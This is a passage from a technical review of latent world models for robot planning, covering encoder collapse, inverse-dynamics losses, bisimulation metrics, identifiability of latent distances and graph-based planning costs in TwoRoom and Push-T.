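In the last measurement, the reward is nearly flat, as it would be under total collapse. The Gaussian regularizer, SIGReg, was active throughout, and making it three times stronger or weaker changed almost nothing (at most 1 success in 400). Adding a decoder for image patches did not help either, and the disc's position still could not be read from the latent state. So neither SIGReg nor this form of reconstruction prevented the encoder from losing everything the task depends on.

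Strohm and colleagues attribute the collapse to how little of the picture the robot's actions change. Under the same random actions, 0.37% of the frame changes per prediction step on SLIM, compared with 0.64% on Push-T. Over 25 steps, Push-T's large T-shaped block moves 27 pixels, while a SLIM object moves about 1 pixel because the small disc rarely hits it. An encoder can therefore leave out the disc and the objects with very little increase in prediction loss.

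The difference between the benchmarks is less than a factor of two, and they also differ in other ways, so it would not prove much on its own. Strohm and colleagues also varied the response within SLIM. Doubling the radius of the objects left the changing fraction at about 0.36%, because the disc still seldom hit them, and the model failed in all 400 attempts. Lighter objects and a larger, faster disc raised the fraction to 1.10% and then 1.65%, and success rose to 10% and 53%. Object size alone therefore does not explain the results. The experiment changed the disc and the objects together and trained one model per condition, so it does not show which change mattered more or where between 0.36% and 1.10% the encoder starts to keep the objects.

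This matters for real robots because they often manipulate small objects. A cup may take up only a small part of a camera image that shows the whole table, and it may hardly ever move in data collected by a robot moving at random.

### The inverse-dynamics repair

Strohm and colleagues repaired the encoder with an inverse-dynamics loss. A forward model predicts the next state from an action, and an inverse model works out the action from two successive states:

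L_inv = ‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖²

where h is a small extra network. If the latents contain nothing about the disc, h can do no better than guess the average action. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to keep whatever reveals which action the robot took. A second term applies the same network to the current latent and the predicted next one, so that predictions also reflect the action. The extra network is discarded after training, and planning works as before.

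Average success over three training runs rose from 0.003 to 0.348. The probe's error fell to 8.5 pixels for the disc and 15 for the objects. On Push-T, plans twice as long as those in training succeeded in 83% of attempts, up from 53%.

Each control in the next table comes from a single training run, so the figure to compare it with is 0.368, the full method's result in the corresponding run.

| Version | Success on SLIM |
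|---|---|
| No inverse-dynamics loss | 0.000 |
| Predictor term alone | 0.010 |
| Encoder term alone | 0.290 |
| Both terms, with actions shuffled between examples | 0.003 |
| Both terms | 0.368 |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder, no inverse-dynamics loss | 0.048 |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder, both terms | 0.163 |

Shuffling the actions removes their information but keeps the extra network and computation, and the benefit disappears. The encoder term accounts for most of the gain, so the training signal that reaches the encoder is what matters. The planner rarely succeeded with the frozen DINOv2 encoder, even though training could not collapse the encoder and its predictions responded to actions. An encoder can keep the relevant information and still yield poor distances. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simple probe can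 recover a quantity perfectly from latents whose distances hardly depend on it.

Success also varied widely by difficulty around the average rate of 0.348. The repaired model succeeded in 99% of easy attempts, 24% of medium ones, 16% of hard ones and none of the very hard ones. The medium result is weak evidence of purposeful pushing, because a policy that ignores the goal and always moves in one direction, chosen with hindsight, solves 20% of those scenes. That policy solves none of the hard scenes, so the 16% there is better evidence. The failures at the very hard level come partly from the time limit, which also stopped the scripted controller in most scenes, and partly from prediction errors that accumulate over a long push.

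The repair did not work for a larger encoder with 22 million parameters. Its predictions responded to actions again, but the success rate was only 3%, and the probe's error for the objects was 72 pixels. When Strohm and colleagues added walls to the scenes, one training run in five failed. Sensitivity to actions is a useful warning sign but a poor measure of quality. Among 28 trained configurations, every one with a sensitivity below about 0.05 failed, while those above it had success rates from 1% to 83%.

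It is also unclear why the repair works for the objects. The robot's action determines how the disc moves, so an encoder could reveal the action by representing only the disc. Strohm and colleagues call the recovery of the objects an empirical finding. They also cite a concurrent study, Boylan and Hokamp's *No Gaussian Required* (2026), in which an inverse-dynamics loss failed for the orientation of the Push-T block, which actions barely change. Training the encoder to predict the arm's actions might therefore preserve the cup's position, but nothing in the loss requires it.

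With the repaired encoder, Strohm and colleagues returned to their original question about sentences and trained a small network to turn the current image and a goal sentence into a goal embedding. Success was 84% at the easy level but only 6% at the medium level and 4% at the hard level. It rose to 25% at both when they split the push into three sentences (get behind the object, push it halfway, finish). Three goal images for the same stages gave 62% at the medium level and 55% at the hard level. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in planning towards a distant goal.

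The rule for moving from one stage to the next affected the success rate. A version that moved on when the latent distance had fallen to a tenth of its starting value, or had stopped improving for three steps, succeeded in about a third of all attempts. A version that waited for the simulator to confirm each stage succeeded in 21.5%, because most pushes never completed the halfway stage. The latent rule did better even though it didn't establish that a stage was complete. That is acceptable for deciding when to try the next stage, but it would be a serious fault in a test of success.

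### Bisimulation metrics and missing rewards

Some collapse is desirable. An encoder for the cup task should give nearly the same latent to two photographs that differ only in lighting, but none of the regularizers above can distinguish this kind of merging from losing information about the cup. Bisimulation metrics are an attempt to define which states should merge. Under these metrics, two states are close if they bring similar rewards now and lead to similar states later. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, give the example of a robot pouring coffee, for which the colour of the walls and the pattern on the mug should make almost no difference.

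For a fixed policy, the distance between states i and j is

d(i, j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ W(P_i, P_j)

where r_i is the expected reward in state i, P_i is the distribution of the states that follow it, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other by the cheapest route. If each state has only one successor, W is simply the distance between the two successors. An earlier method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, trains an encoder so that distances between latents match d. The appeal for control is that d is never smaller than the difference between the two states' expected future rewards, so states that merge are equally good places to be under that policy.

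The weakness is that all distances in this metric originate in rewards. Let D be the largest distance between any two states and Δ the largest difference in reward. The successors of two states are at most D apart, so D ≤ Δ + γD, which gives

D ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

If the reward is zero everywhere, Δ is zero, and so is D. All states are then equivalent, and an encoder that matches the metric perfectly maps them all to the same point. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2023) proves a corresponding result for a version based on cosine distance.

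Distances between states can also become small when rewards are rare but not all zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that, when each state has one successor, the average distance between states equals the average difference in reward divided by 1 − γ, taken over the states that the policy visits in the long run. With γ = 0.99, the average distance is 50 if half of those states give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, but about 0.2 if only one state in a thousand gives a reward of 1. Because the distances depend only on the current policy's rewards, states can merge even when a better policy would find rewards that separate them, as can happen before an agent first reaches its goal.

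A latent-distance reward makes the collapse self-sustaining if it comes from the same encoder. Once the encoder is constant, the reward is the same in every state, so Δ is zero and only a constant encoder satisfies the metric. A reward from outside the encoder, such as one from a sensor on the table, would break this cycle as soon as the agent triggered it.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proposed a solution with three parts. They limited the length of the latents to prevent the opposite failure, in which distances grow without bound. They added a curiosity reward for reaching states that the agent's model predicted badly, so that rewards would differ between states even before the agent found the real reward. They also added an inverse-dynamics loss, as Strohm and colleagues did five years later. The curiosity reward alone could not repair an encoder that had already collapsed completely,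 because a constant predictor would then make no errors and the curiosity reward would be zero. The inverse-dynamics loss doesn't depend on rewards, so it still provides a training signal in that case.

They tested the repair on modified control tasks, including one in which the agent had to balance a pole and earned a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. Deep Bisimulation for Control performed poorly. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that uses no bisimulation metric, solved the basic version but failed when the observations contained many irrelevant random numbers. The method that limits latent length and adds a curiosity reward solved both versions. On a task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, only methods with both the curiosity reward and the limit on latent length made progress.

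*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) instead replaces the true rewards in the metric with predicted ones. Its predictor outputs a Gaussian distribution with a minimum spread, and the metric compares random samples from it. The paper proves that the largest distance among states without reward is then positive on average. This guarantee comes from the sampling noise, since two independent samples from the same Gaussian with standard deviation σ differ by 2σ/√π on average, even if both belong to the same state. The noise keeps the metric from shrinking to zero, but noise of equal size everywhere adds the same amount to every pair of states, so it cannot make a state with the cup on its spot closer to the goal than a state with the cup on the floor. Any useful ordering has to come from the predicted average rewards and the learned dynamics.

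The method nevertheless did well in simulated manipulation from camera images, with best success rates of 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing one back to a target. Predicted rewards generally worked better than true ones in a comparison on three tasks without exploration bonuses. Liang and colleagues suggest that the predictor may also help by generalizing from the first few rewards to similar situations. The results support the method more strongly than this explanation, because each task had three training runs and no test separated this effect from the noise.

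*JEPA-Bisim* drops rewards from the metric altogether, so that the encoder can learn before anyone has chosen a task. By the bound above, the only bounded metric that satisfies the remaining equation is zero everywhere, and Toso and colleagues acknowledge that their loss allows collapse. They prevent it with variance-covariance terms, but the standard form of these terms would preserve whatever varies most in the features. For DINOv2 and two other pretrained encoders, the direction of greatest variance in the navigation task mostly reflected the background and layout. They therefore changed the terms to preserve variance in other directions.

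This made planning much less sensitive to changes in appearance. In the navigation task, strongly altering the background cut DINO-WM's success from 80% to 48%, while the new method stayed at 78%. On Push-T with only 1,000 training samples, DINO-WM started at 48% success and the new method at 36%. Across five visual changes, DINO-WM lost an average of 48% of its original success rate, and the new method lost 8%. The approach relies on irrelevant features accounting for most of the variance. If the largest source of variation in a scene were the object the robot has to move, the same rule would not protect that object.

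## Why latent distances are not fixed by the data

An encoder can avoid collapse and keep all the information about the cup, yet still put a misleading distance between two photographs. Whether the data rule this out depends on identifiability, the property that the data and the training objective determine the latents up to a stated class of transformations. If that class contains only rotations, every successful training run gives the same distances. For many models the class is much larger, and two equally good encoders can then give different answers about which of two states is closer to the goal.

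### Equally good models with different distances

Take a model with a distribution of latents, a decoder g that turns latents into images, and an encoder f that turns images back into latents. Let T be an invertible map of the latent space onto itself that preserves the distribution, so that T(z) is distributed exactly like z. Now replace the encoder with T(f), which applies T after encoding, and the decoder with g(T⁻¹), which undoes T before decoding. For every image s,

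g(T⁻¹(T(f(s)))) = g(f(s))

so the new pair rebuilds each image exactly as the old pair did. It also generates new images with the same probabilities, because the latents have the same distribution as before. More images of the same kind can't favour either model. But for a goal image s*, the reward changes from −‖f(s) − f(s*)‖ to −‖T(f(s)) − T(f(s*))‖, and T need not preserve distances.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, describe how large this freedom is. For a simple model with a linear decoder and Gaussian latents, the only such maps are rotations, which preserve distances. For a flexible neural decoder, they include smooth warps of the whole space. When Syrota and colleagues retrained the same model on measurements of gene activity in cells, the cells formed similar clusters each time, but the distances between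 clusters changed considerably.

A variational autoencoder like RIG's can break some of these ties, because the plausible latents for each image form an ellipse lined up with the coordinate axes. A warp would tilt or bend many of these ellipses into shapes that this encoder cannot output. The warped model then has a worse training loss, even though its decoder generates the same images. Syrota and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Rolínek and others that standard methods for giving each factor of variation its own coordinate work only under this restriction. Syrota and colleagues suspect that the success of those methods is an artefact of a poor approximation. The restriction makes some encoders preferable to others, but there is no reason the preferred one should have the distances a robot needs.

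### A warp that reverses the preferred state

A two-dimensional example shows how much latent distances can change. Suppose the latents follow a standard Gaussian centred on the origin. The map T rotates each point about the origin by the angle π(r − 1), where r is the point's distance from the origin, so each ring around the origin turns as a whole by an amount that depends on its radius. This leaves the distribution unchanged because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction. T is also invertible, since turning each ring back restores every point.

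Let the goal embedding be (1, 0), and let two states have embeddings x = (2, 0) and y = (0, 1). The ring of radius 1 does not turn, so the goal and y do not move. The ring of radius 2 makes half a turn, which takes x to (−2, 0).

| State | Distance to the goal before T | Distance to the goal after T |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 3 |
| y | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A planner choosing between a plan that ends at x and one that ends at y would pick x with the first encoder and y with the second, even though the images are the same and both models fit them equally well.

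T can change distances even for states close to the goal. The state (1.1, 0) starts 0.1 from the goal, but T turns it by 18 degrees and leaves it 0.34 away. A state on the ring of radius 1 that starts 0.2 away stays 0.2 away. With a success threshold of 0.25, both states count as successes before the warp, but only the second does afterwards.

### Which changes affect the agent

Many changes to the latents make no difference to the agent, or only a small one. The reward formulas themselves show which ones matter.

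Rotating, reflecting or shifting all the latents together preserves every Euclidean distance, so the rewards don't change. Scaling them all by the same factor preserves the ranking of states and of whole trajectories, although any success threshold has to be scaled too.

Unlike Euclidean distance, the L1 distance, which V-JEPA 2 uses for planning, can change when the latent space is rotated. Suppose one state differs from the goal by (1, 1) and another by (1.5, 0). Their L1 distances are 2 and 1.5, so the second state is nearer. After a 45-degree rotation, the distances are about 1.41 and 2.12, so the first state is nearer. If the data determine an encoder only up to rotation, they therefore determine Euclidean rewards but not L1 rewards.

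A monotone change to the distance, such as squaring it, keeps the nearest state nearest, so a planner that scores only the predicted final state makes the same choice. A policy that collects reward at every step may choose differently, because the change can alter which path has the smallest total distance. If one path has distances 2 and 2 over two steps and another has 3 and 0.5, the second has the smaller total (3.5 against 4). When the distances are squared, the first has the smaller total (8 against 9.25).

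A general warp can change all of these comparisons. It preserves only whether a latent equals the goal embedding, because an invertible map never sends two different latents to the same point. A reward of one for an exact match and zero otherwise therefore stays the same under any warp. But two camera images of the same table are almost never identical, so in practice the reward needs a distance or a threshold, and the warp changes both.

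### The classical impossibility results

The problem is older than modern encoders. Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent variables from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence alone does not determine the original variables, since one can construct independent variables from almost any data. With two measurements, for example, the first variable can be the rank of the first measurement among all cases, and the second can be the rank of the second measurement among cases with the same value of the first. These two ranks are independent whatever the original variables were, and swapping the measurements generally gives a different pair.

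Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 for disentanglement, the attempt to give each factor of variation its own latent coordinate. If the latents are independent, infinitely many invertible maps preserve their distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. Without further assumptions, a method trained only on the images cannot distinguish the separated version from the mixed ones.

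Both results concern collections of separate observations. A robot's recordings contain more information, because the frames come in order and the actions taken between them are known. Most of the positive results depend on either the order or the actions.

### Recovering the latents up to rotation

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that, under strong assumptions, the order of frames can be enough. LeJEPA is a training method with two parts. An alignment term pulls together the latents of related images, such as consecutive frames. SIGReg, the regularizer that LeWorldModel also uses, pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian.

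The theory assumes that a few true variables, such as positions and angles, generate each image. These variables are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each changes through a predictable part plus independent noise. The main theorem adds that they are Gaussian and drift in a particular way:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where z and z′ are the true variables in two related frames, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the frames. Let h be the map from the N true variables to the latents. The alignment loss is

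L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

According to Theorem 1, if h(z) is standard Gaussian, this loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N and reaches that minimum only when h is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Such an encoder preserves every Euclidean distance between the true variables.

The proof shows that any curvature in h makes the latents harder to keep aligned. Since every latent has variance 1, minimizing the loss means maximizing the correlation between each latent and its own value in the next frame. Any such latent is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which play the role for Gaussian variables that sine waves play for periodic signals. For one variable, the first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The expected next value of z is ρz, and the expected next value of z² − 1 is ρ²(z² − 1). In general, a polynomial of degree k shrinks by ρᵏ, and polynomials of different degrees do not correlate across frames.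 If a latent has a share w₁ of its variance in degree 1, w₂ in degree 2 and so on, its correlation with its next value is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1 and ρ is below 1, so this sum can equal ρ only if all the variance is in degree 1. Each latent is then a linear function of the true variables. Because the latents are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, the linear map has to be a rotation or reflection.

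This explains how alignment rules out the warp T in the example. SIGReg does not penalize T, because T maps a standard Gaussian to a standard Gaussian. But consecutive frames usually lie at slightly different radii, so T rotates them by different angles. The points (1.9, 0) and (2.1, 0) are 0.2 apart before the warp and about 1.25 apart after it. Klindt and colleagues don't report the alignment loss for such a warp, but it can be calculated from their formulas. Linear terms account for only about 1% of T's variance, and terms of degree 3 or higher account for the rest, so with ρ = 0.9 the loss is at least 1.07, compared with a minimum of 0.4. As the steps between frames shrink, the warp's loss approaches 1 + π² (almost 11) times the minimum.

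They also trained encoders on data warped in nearly the same way. Their "spiral" turns each point by πr, which differs from T only by a half-turn of the whole plane. The input was already Gaussian, so SIGReg had nothing to correct, but the encoder still recovered the original arrangement up to rotation.

### How far the guarantee extends

Theorem 2 is a converse to Theorem 1. Within the broader class of worlds, if training with uncorrelated, unit-variance latents always produces a linear map, then the true variables must be Gaussian. For other distributions, a variable's slowest-changing feature still always increases or always decreases with the variable, but along a curve. In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian variables are the one case that cannot be separated. Gaussian variables alone don't guarantee a linear map. A transition that flips the sign of every value between −1 and 1 also preserves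 the Gaussian distribution, but the Hermite argument no longer applies.

The variables must also change at similar speeds, with the fastest changing less than twice as fast as the slowest. Suppose the correlation from one frame to the next is 0.99 for the light and 0.9 for the cup's position. The second-degree polynomial of the light then has a correlation of about 0.98, and even the tenth-degree polynomial has about 0.904. An encoder with ten outputs, required only to keep them uncorrelated with equal variance, would get a lower alignment loss by outputting ten polynomials of the light than by including the cup's position. When Klindt and colleagues tried variables with unequal speeds, the encoder returned the second-degree polynomial of the slow variable instead of the fast variable.

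Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and Theorem 3 bounds the resulting error. Let δ be the excess alignment loss and ε the deviation of the latents' covariance from that of a standard Gaussian. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

The guarantee weakens when consecutive frames are nearly identical. If ε is zero and δ is 0.01, the bound is about 0.12 for ρ = 0.95 but 0.76 for ρ = 0.99. The bound also limits only the average error over the data distribution. A planner searches for the best-scoring state, which could be a rare one with a far larger error, so a small average error doesn't guarantee a good plan.

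Theorem 4 shows that if the encoder is a rotation of the true variables and the cost is unaffected by rotation, planning in the latent space gives the same best plan and the same cost as planning with the true variables. Squared Euclidean distance to a goal is such a cost if the same encoder produces the goal embedding. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) describes the identifiability result as the condition under which latent distances become physically meaningful. However, Theorem 4 assumes the effects of actions are known, and a robot has to learn those too.

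The argument against the warp is weaker when the latents are learned with a world model. LeJEPA compares two latents directly, but LeWorldModel compares the next latent with a prediction, and a flexible predictor can learn warped dynamics. In a simulator without randomness, suppose the predictor p predicts the next latent perfectly. A predictor that undoes T, applies p and then applies T is also perfect for the warped encoder. Both models have zero prediction loss and the same Gaussian distribution, so they score equally on the training objective. Random changes would restore some of the penalty, because the warp stretches unpredictable differences, and the simpler map may be easier for a network to learn. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that an expressive predictor could absorb a nonlinear distortion. In their test with eight variables it did not. Linear recovery, measured by R² (the share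 of variance that a linear fit explains), was 0.989 without a predictor and 0.988 with a nonlinear one.

### Tests on synthetic data and a simulated arm

Experiments support the theorems well when their assumptions are met. On artificial data from an unknown nonlinear mixture, SIGReg gave an R² above 0.999 for every number of variables tested from 2 to 2,048. At 4,096 variables R² fell to 0.66, but increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 brought it back to 0.999. This test was favourable because the encoder had the same structure as the inverse of the mixture. The results also depend on how the loss terms are weighted. In a search over settings for two-dimensional data, the best settings gave an R² above 0.97, but giving SIGReg the same weight as alignment brought it close to zero.

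A more realistic test used images of a simulated arm with two joints. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from a Gaussian and let them drift as the theory requires, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.99. They then took the angles from 10,000 recordings of a trained policy in LeWorldModel's data set. The same renderer produced the images, but a linear function of the angles never explained more than about half of the variance in the latents.

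The policy had changed the data distribution. The wrist spent much of its time near two positions, and the two joints moved at different speeds. The spacing of the paired images also mattered. When they were one or two frames apart, a linear readout could barely recover the second joint's angle from the latents, but at eight frames apart the R² was about 0.8 for both joints. Since the recordings violated several assumptions at once, the experiment doesn't show which violation degraded the result. It does show that the assumptions conflict with how robot data is often collected, because many data sets consist of purposeful behaviour, such as the expert episodes that trained LeWorldModel on Push-T.

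The errors carried over to planning. For 30 pairs of start and goal positions, Klindt and colleagues drew a straight line between the two latents and found the arm positions along it. When the encoder was trained on Gaussian data, the paths were statistically indistinguishable from straight lines in the true joint angles. When it was trained on the policy's recordings, the paths were longer. This tests the geometry of the latent space but leaves out the action search and prediction errors of real planning.

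### Distances along the data manifold

Syrota and colleagues identify distances instead of coordinates. If two models generate the same distribution of images, their decoders trace out the same surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all images. The models differ only in the coordinates they assign to points on this surface, and the length of a path along it does not depend on those coordinates.

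To measure a path γ(t) through the latent space, one decodes it and adds up how much the image changes along the way:

length(γ) = ∫ ‖J(γ(t)) γ′(t)‖ dt

where J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. The length of the shortest such path between two latents is their geodesic distance. Syrota and colleagues prove that this distance is the same for every equivalent model, as are angles and volumes on the surface. The proof assumes a smooth decoder that never gives two latents the same image and never flattens a direction of the latent space.

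In the worked example, suppose the original decoder preserves distances. The geodesic distance from x to the goal is then 1 under both encoders. After the warp, the straight line from (−2, 0) to (1, 0) has length 3, but the shortest path along the manifold is a curve through the latent space whose decoded length is still 1, so x remains the preferred state. Syrota and colleagues also prove that Euclidean latent distances are identifiable only if the manifold has no curvature, which strongly restricts what the decoder can represent.

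They tested the theory by training 30 models from different random starts and measuring distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. One set of models learned three kinds of handwritten digit and satisfied all the assumptions. The other learned photographs of faces with an ordinary variational autoencoder, which may give two latents the same image. In both cases, geodesic distances varied less between models, relative to their average, than Euclidean distances did. The difference was clear, with t-statistics of −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces. But Syrota and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Moschella and others that found Euclidean distances stable enough in practice for comparing models.

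Geodesic distances would take a robot a lot of computation. Each one requires a separate search for the shortest path, and a planner like LeWorldModel's needs thousands of distances for a single plan. A JEPA also has no decoder with which to measure geodesic distances.

Someone has to choose how to measure a change in the image. Syrota and colleagues accept this as a drawback and argue that most data come with natural units. For camera images, the usual choice is the difference between pixels. Adding up that difference along a path would make a 40 cm push of a cup count as longer than a 10 cm push, which the ordinary pixel score can fail to do. The resulting distance would be the same in every training run, but it would still weight the arm more heavily than the cup.

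### Separating individual variables

Rotating the latent space leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but mixes the variables. If one latent combines the cup's position with the arm's pose, a designer can't make the cup's position matter more by increasing the weight of a single latent. Two later studies try to recover the variables separately.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts with latents that are already correct up to rotation and looks for the rotation in which each latent affects as few parts of the observation as possible. If one variable affects only the left half of an image and another affects only the right half, mixing them produces two latents that each affect the whole image, so the unmixed latents have fewer dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that this criterion recovers every variable up to sign and order, provided that no two variables affect exactly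 the same set of observed quantities and that their effects don't cancel in special ways. The set affected by one variable may contain the set affected by another, so a lamp that affects every pixel does not prevent recovery of an object that affects only some of them.

In simulated and rendered scenes, the method came close to a rotation fitted with the true labels. Zheng and colleagues have not tried it on a physical robot, and they suggest that variables with identical effects may not occur in the real world. That seems optimistic for raw pixels. In the theorem, a variable's effects include every pixel it can affect in any state, so if a cup can stand anywhere on the table, its left-right and forward-back positions affect the same pixels. The practical version of the method compares effects state by state and might still separate the two positions, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

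*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses the robot's actions instead. Its theorem does not require Gaussian variables. It shows that each variable can be recovered separately if different actions change the variables' transitions in sufficiently different ways, with at least 2d + 1 suitable actions for d variables. This condition fails if the actions do not affect one of the variables. For example, if the arm cannot influence the room's lighting, the lighting changes in the same way after every action, and the theorem no longer applies to the system as a whole.

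Even when the theorem applies, the encoder may still distort each axis by a different invertible function. Suppose a position runs from 0 to 1 and the goal is 0.5. A state at 0.75 is closer to the goal than one at 0.2. If the encoder outputs the square of the position, the goal becomes 0.25 and the two states become about 0.56 and 0.04, so the second is now closer. Recovering each variable separately therefore does not determine how states rank by distance to the goal.

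### What a faithful map leaves open

DSReg avoids that distortion because it only rotates latents that are already correct. Rotation also leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, so DSReg helps only when someone uses the separated variables to define a different reward.

The theory behind LeJEPA describes the true variables in standardized units, each with variance 1, and SIGReg trains the latents to match. How much each variable counts toward the distance therefore depends on how the data were collected. Suppose the cup's position has a standard deviation of 5 cm in the training data. A cup 5 cm off its spot is then one unit from the goal, the same as an arm whose pose is off by one standard deviation. In another data set, where the cup's standard deviation is 20 cm, the same 5 cm error counts as only a quarter of a unit. A robot choosing which of the two errors to correct would be indifferent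 in the first case and would leave the cup misplaced in the second, even though both encoders could be perfect by the standard of Theorem 1.

Knowing the true variables doesn't determine how to weigh centimetres of cup movement against degrees of arm rotation. The designer may care only about the cup, but a single goal photograph doesn't show that. Distance in the true coordinates also doesn't account for obstacles, such as a wall between the cup and its target position. Once the variables are separate, the designer can give the arm a weight of zero, but someone still has to find out which latent represents the cup, using labelled examples or deliberate tests such as moving the cup by hand and seeing which latent changes.

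## Latent distance and the steps needed to reach the goal

Reachability is the number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to another, and it depends on the obstacles between them. The clearest measurements come from TwoRoom, the dot-and-door task where LeWorldModel had its weakest result. The camera looks straight down and nothing else moves, so the image depends only on the dot's two coordinates. The shortest path through the door therefore gives the true distance to the goal from any position.

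Latent distance can mislead a planner here in two ways. The encoder may distort the floor plan, giving distant positions nearby latents. Even if latent distance matched straight-line distance on the floor, it would be small for two positions close together on opposite sides of the wall, no matter how long the route around it is.

### False low-cost regions in TwoRoom

You and colleagues trained LeWorldModel and tested it on goals in the other room, 25, 50 or 75 steps ahead in the same recording. The agent had twice that many steps to get there. It succeeded in 91% of attempts at the nearest goals, 66% at the middle distance and 27% at the farthest. In every failed attempt, the dot stayed in one small area until time ran out.

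To find out why, they mapped the cost that the planner minimizes. They placed the dot at 1,882 positions on a fine grid, encoded each image and computed its squared distance to the goal embedding. For one goal, they compared this cost with the length of the shortest path to the goal using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the correlation was 0.91. Over both rooms it was −0.17, so positions with a lower cost tended slightly, if anything, to have longer paths to the goal. The simulator counts an attempt as successful within 16 pixels, so the cost was reliable only at positions that already counted as successes.

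The maps also contained false low-cost regions, which are areas far from the goal where the cost is much lower than in their surroundings. In three of the failures, the dot stopped 83, 93 and 109 pixels from the goal by the shortest path. It stopped once in a pocket beside the door, once in a far corner of the starting room, and once at that room's far wall. The costs at the pocket and the corner were among the lowest 5% on their maps. A planner that minimizes cost will stay in such a place if it searches 25 steps ahead and finds only higher costs in every direction.

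### How a curved latent space misleads the planner

You et al. propose that the latents lie near a curved surface, or manifold, while the planner measures distance straight through the space around it. Suppose, for example, that the latents for positions in a bent corridor lie along a 300-degree arc of a circle with radius 1, with the goal at one end. A state at angle θ (in radians) from the goal is 2 sin(θ/2) away in a straight line but θ away along the arc.

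| Angle from the goal | Straight-line distance | Distance along the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 2.09 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 3.14 |
| 240° | 1.73 | 4.19 |
| 300° | 1.00 | 5.24 |

The far end of the corridor is as close to the goal in a straight line as a state only a fifth of the way along. An agent at the far end has to double its straight-line distance from the goal before that distance starts to fall. If its plans reach only as far as 240 degrees, the best plan by this measure is to stay where it is.

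You and colleagues checked that the latents still contained the dot's position by reducing them to two dimensions with five standard methods. The three methods that rely on each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, with some smooth stretching. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and a method that preserves straight-line distances both folded the rooms over each other. The encoder had kept the dot's position, as the probes of Maes and colleagues had already indicated, but straight-line distance between latents captured it poorly.

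### Measuring distance along the surface

You and colleagues estimate a distance much like the geodesic one, but from the training images alone and without a decoder. Their Neighborhood Graph Cost works as follows:

1. Encode 5,000 training images, each from a different recording.
2. Connect two latents if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and give the connection a length equal to their Euclidean distance.
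3. Compute the shortest route through the graph between every pair of latents, and store the results.
4. During planning, attach the goal embedding and each predicted latent to their four nearest points in the graph.

The cost of a predicted latent q for a goal embedding g is then

C(q, g) = min (‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − g‖)

where v_i is one of the four points nearest to q, v_j is one of the four nearest to g, and D_ij is the stored route length between them. If q and g are already close neighbours, the cost is simply their Euclidean distance. The encoder, predictor and search stay the same, and each search takes at most 7% longer.

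The table gives success rates for goals 25 steps ahead and for the farthest goals, which were 75 steps ahead on TwoRoom and 100 on the other tasks. Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm, and Cube is a simulated task of moving a cube.

| Task | Euclidean, near | Graph, near | Euclidean, far | Graph, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 91% | 100% | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher | 100% | 99% | 81% | 100% |
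| Cube | 48% | 58% | 35% | 51% |
| Push-T | 91% | 91% | 13% | 28% |

Part of this gain could have come from stopping the planner from exploiting prediction errors, since a predicted latent that resembles no training image gets a high graph cost. You et al. tested this by keeping the four attachment points but replacing the routes between them with straight lines. Success at the farthest TwoRoom goals was then 41%, well short of 95%, and on Cube and Push-T this version did slightly worse than the original cost. Searching four times as many candidate plans improved success with the Euclidean cost by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task.

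The most informative test replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, so that every prediction was exact. On the farthest TwoRoom goals, planning succeeded in 19% of 100 trials with the Euclidean cost and in all of them with the graph cost. The success rates were 38% and 74% on Cube, and 13% and 36% on Push-T. Prediction errors cannot explain these gaps, so the fault lay in the Euclidean cost. The planning procedure is therefore a more likely explanation than the predictor for LeWorldModel's weak result on TwoRoom.

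Using the simulator's exact predictions made the Euclidean cost perform 5 to 8 points worse on TwoRoom at each distance. With goals 25 steps ahead, the planner failed 16 times using the simulator, but it had solved 11 of those cases using the learned predictor. In all 11 failures, the dot stopped beside the door, where moving towards the goal raises the true cost before lowering it. You et al. suggest that prediction errors had sometimes made the cost of moving forward look lower than it was. If so, improving a world model can hurt an agent with a bad cost, because the agent follows that cost more closely.

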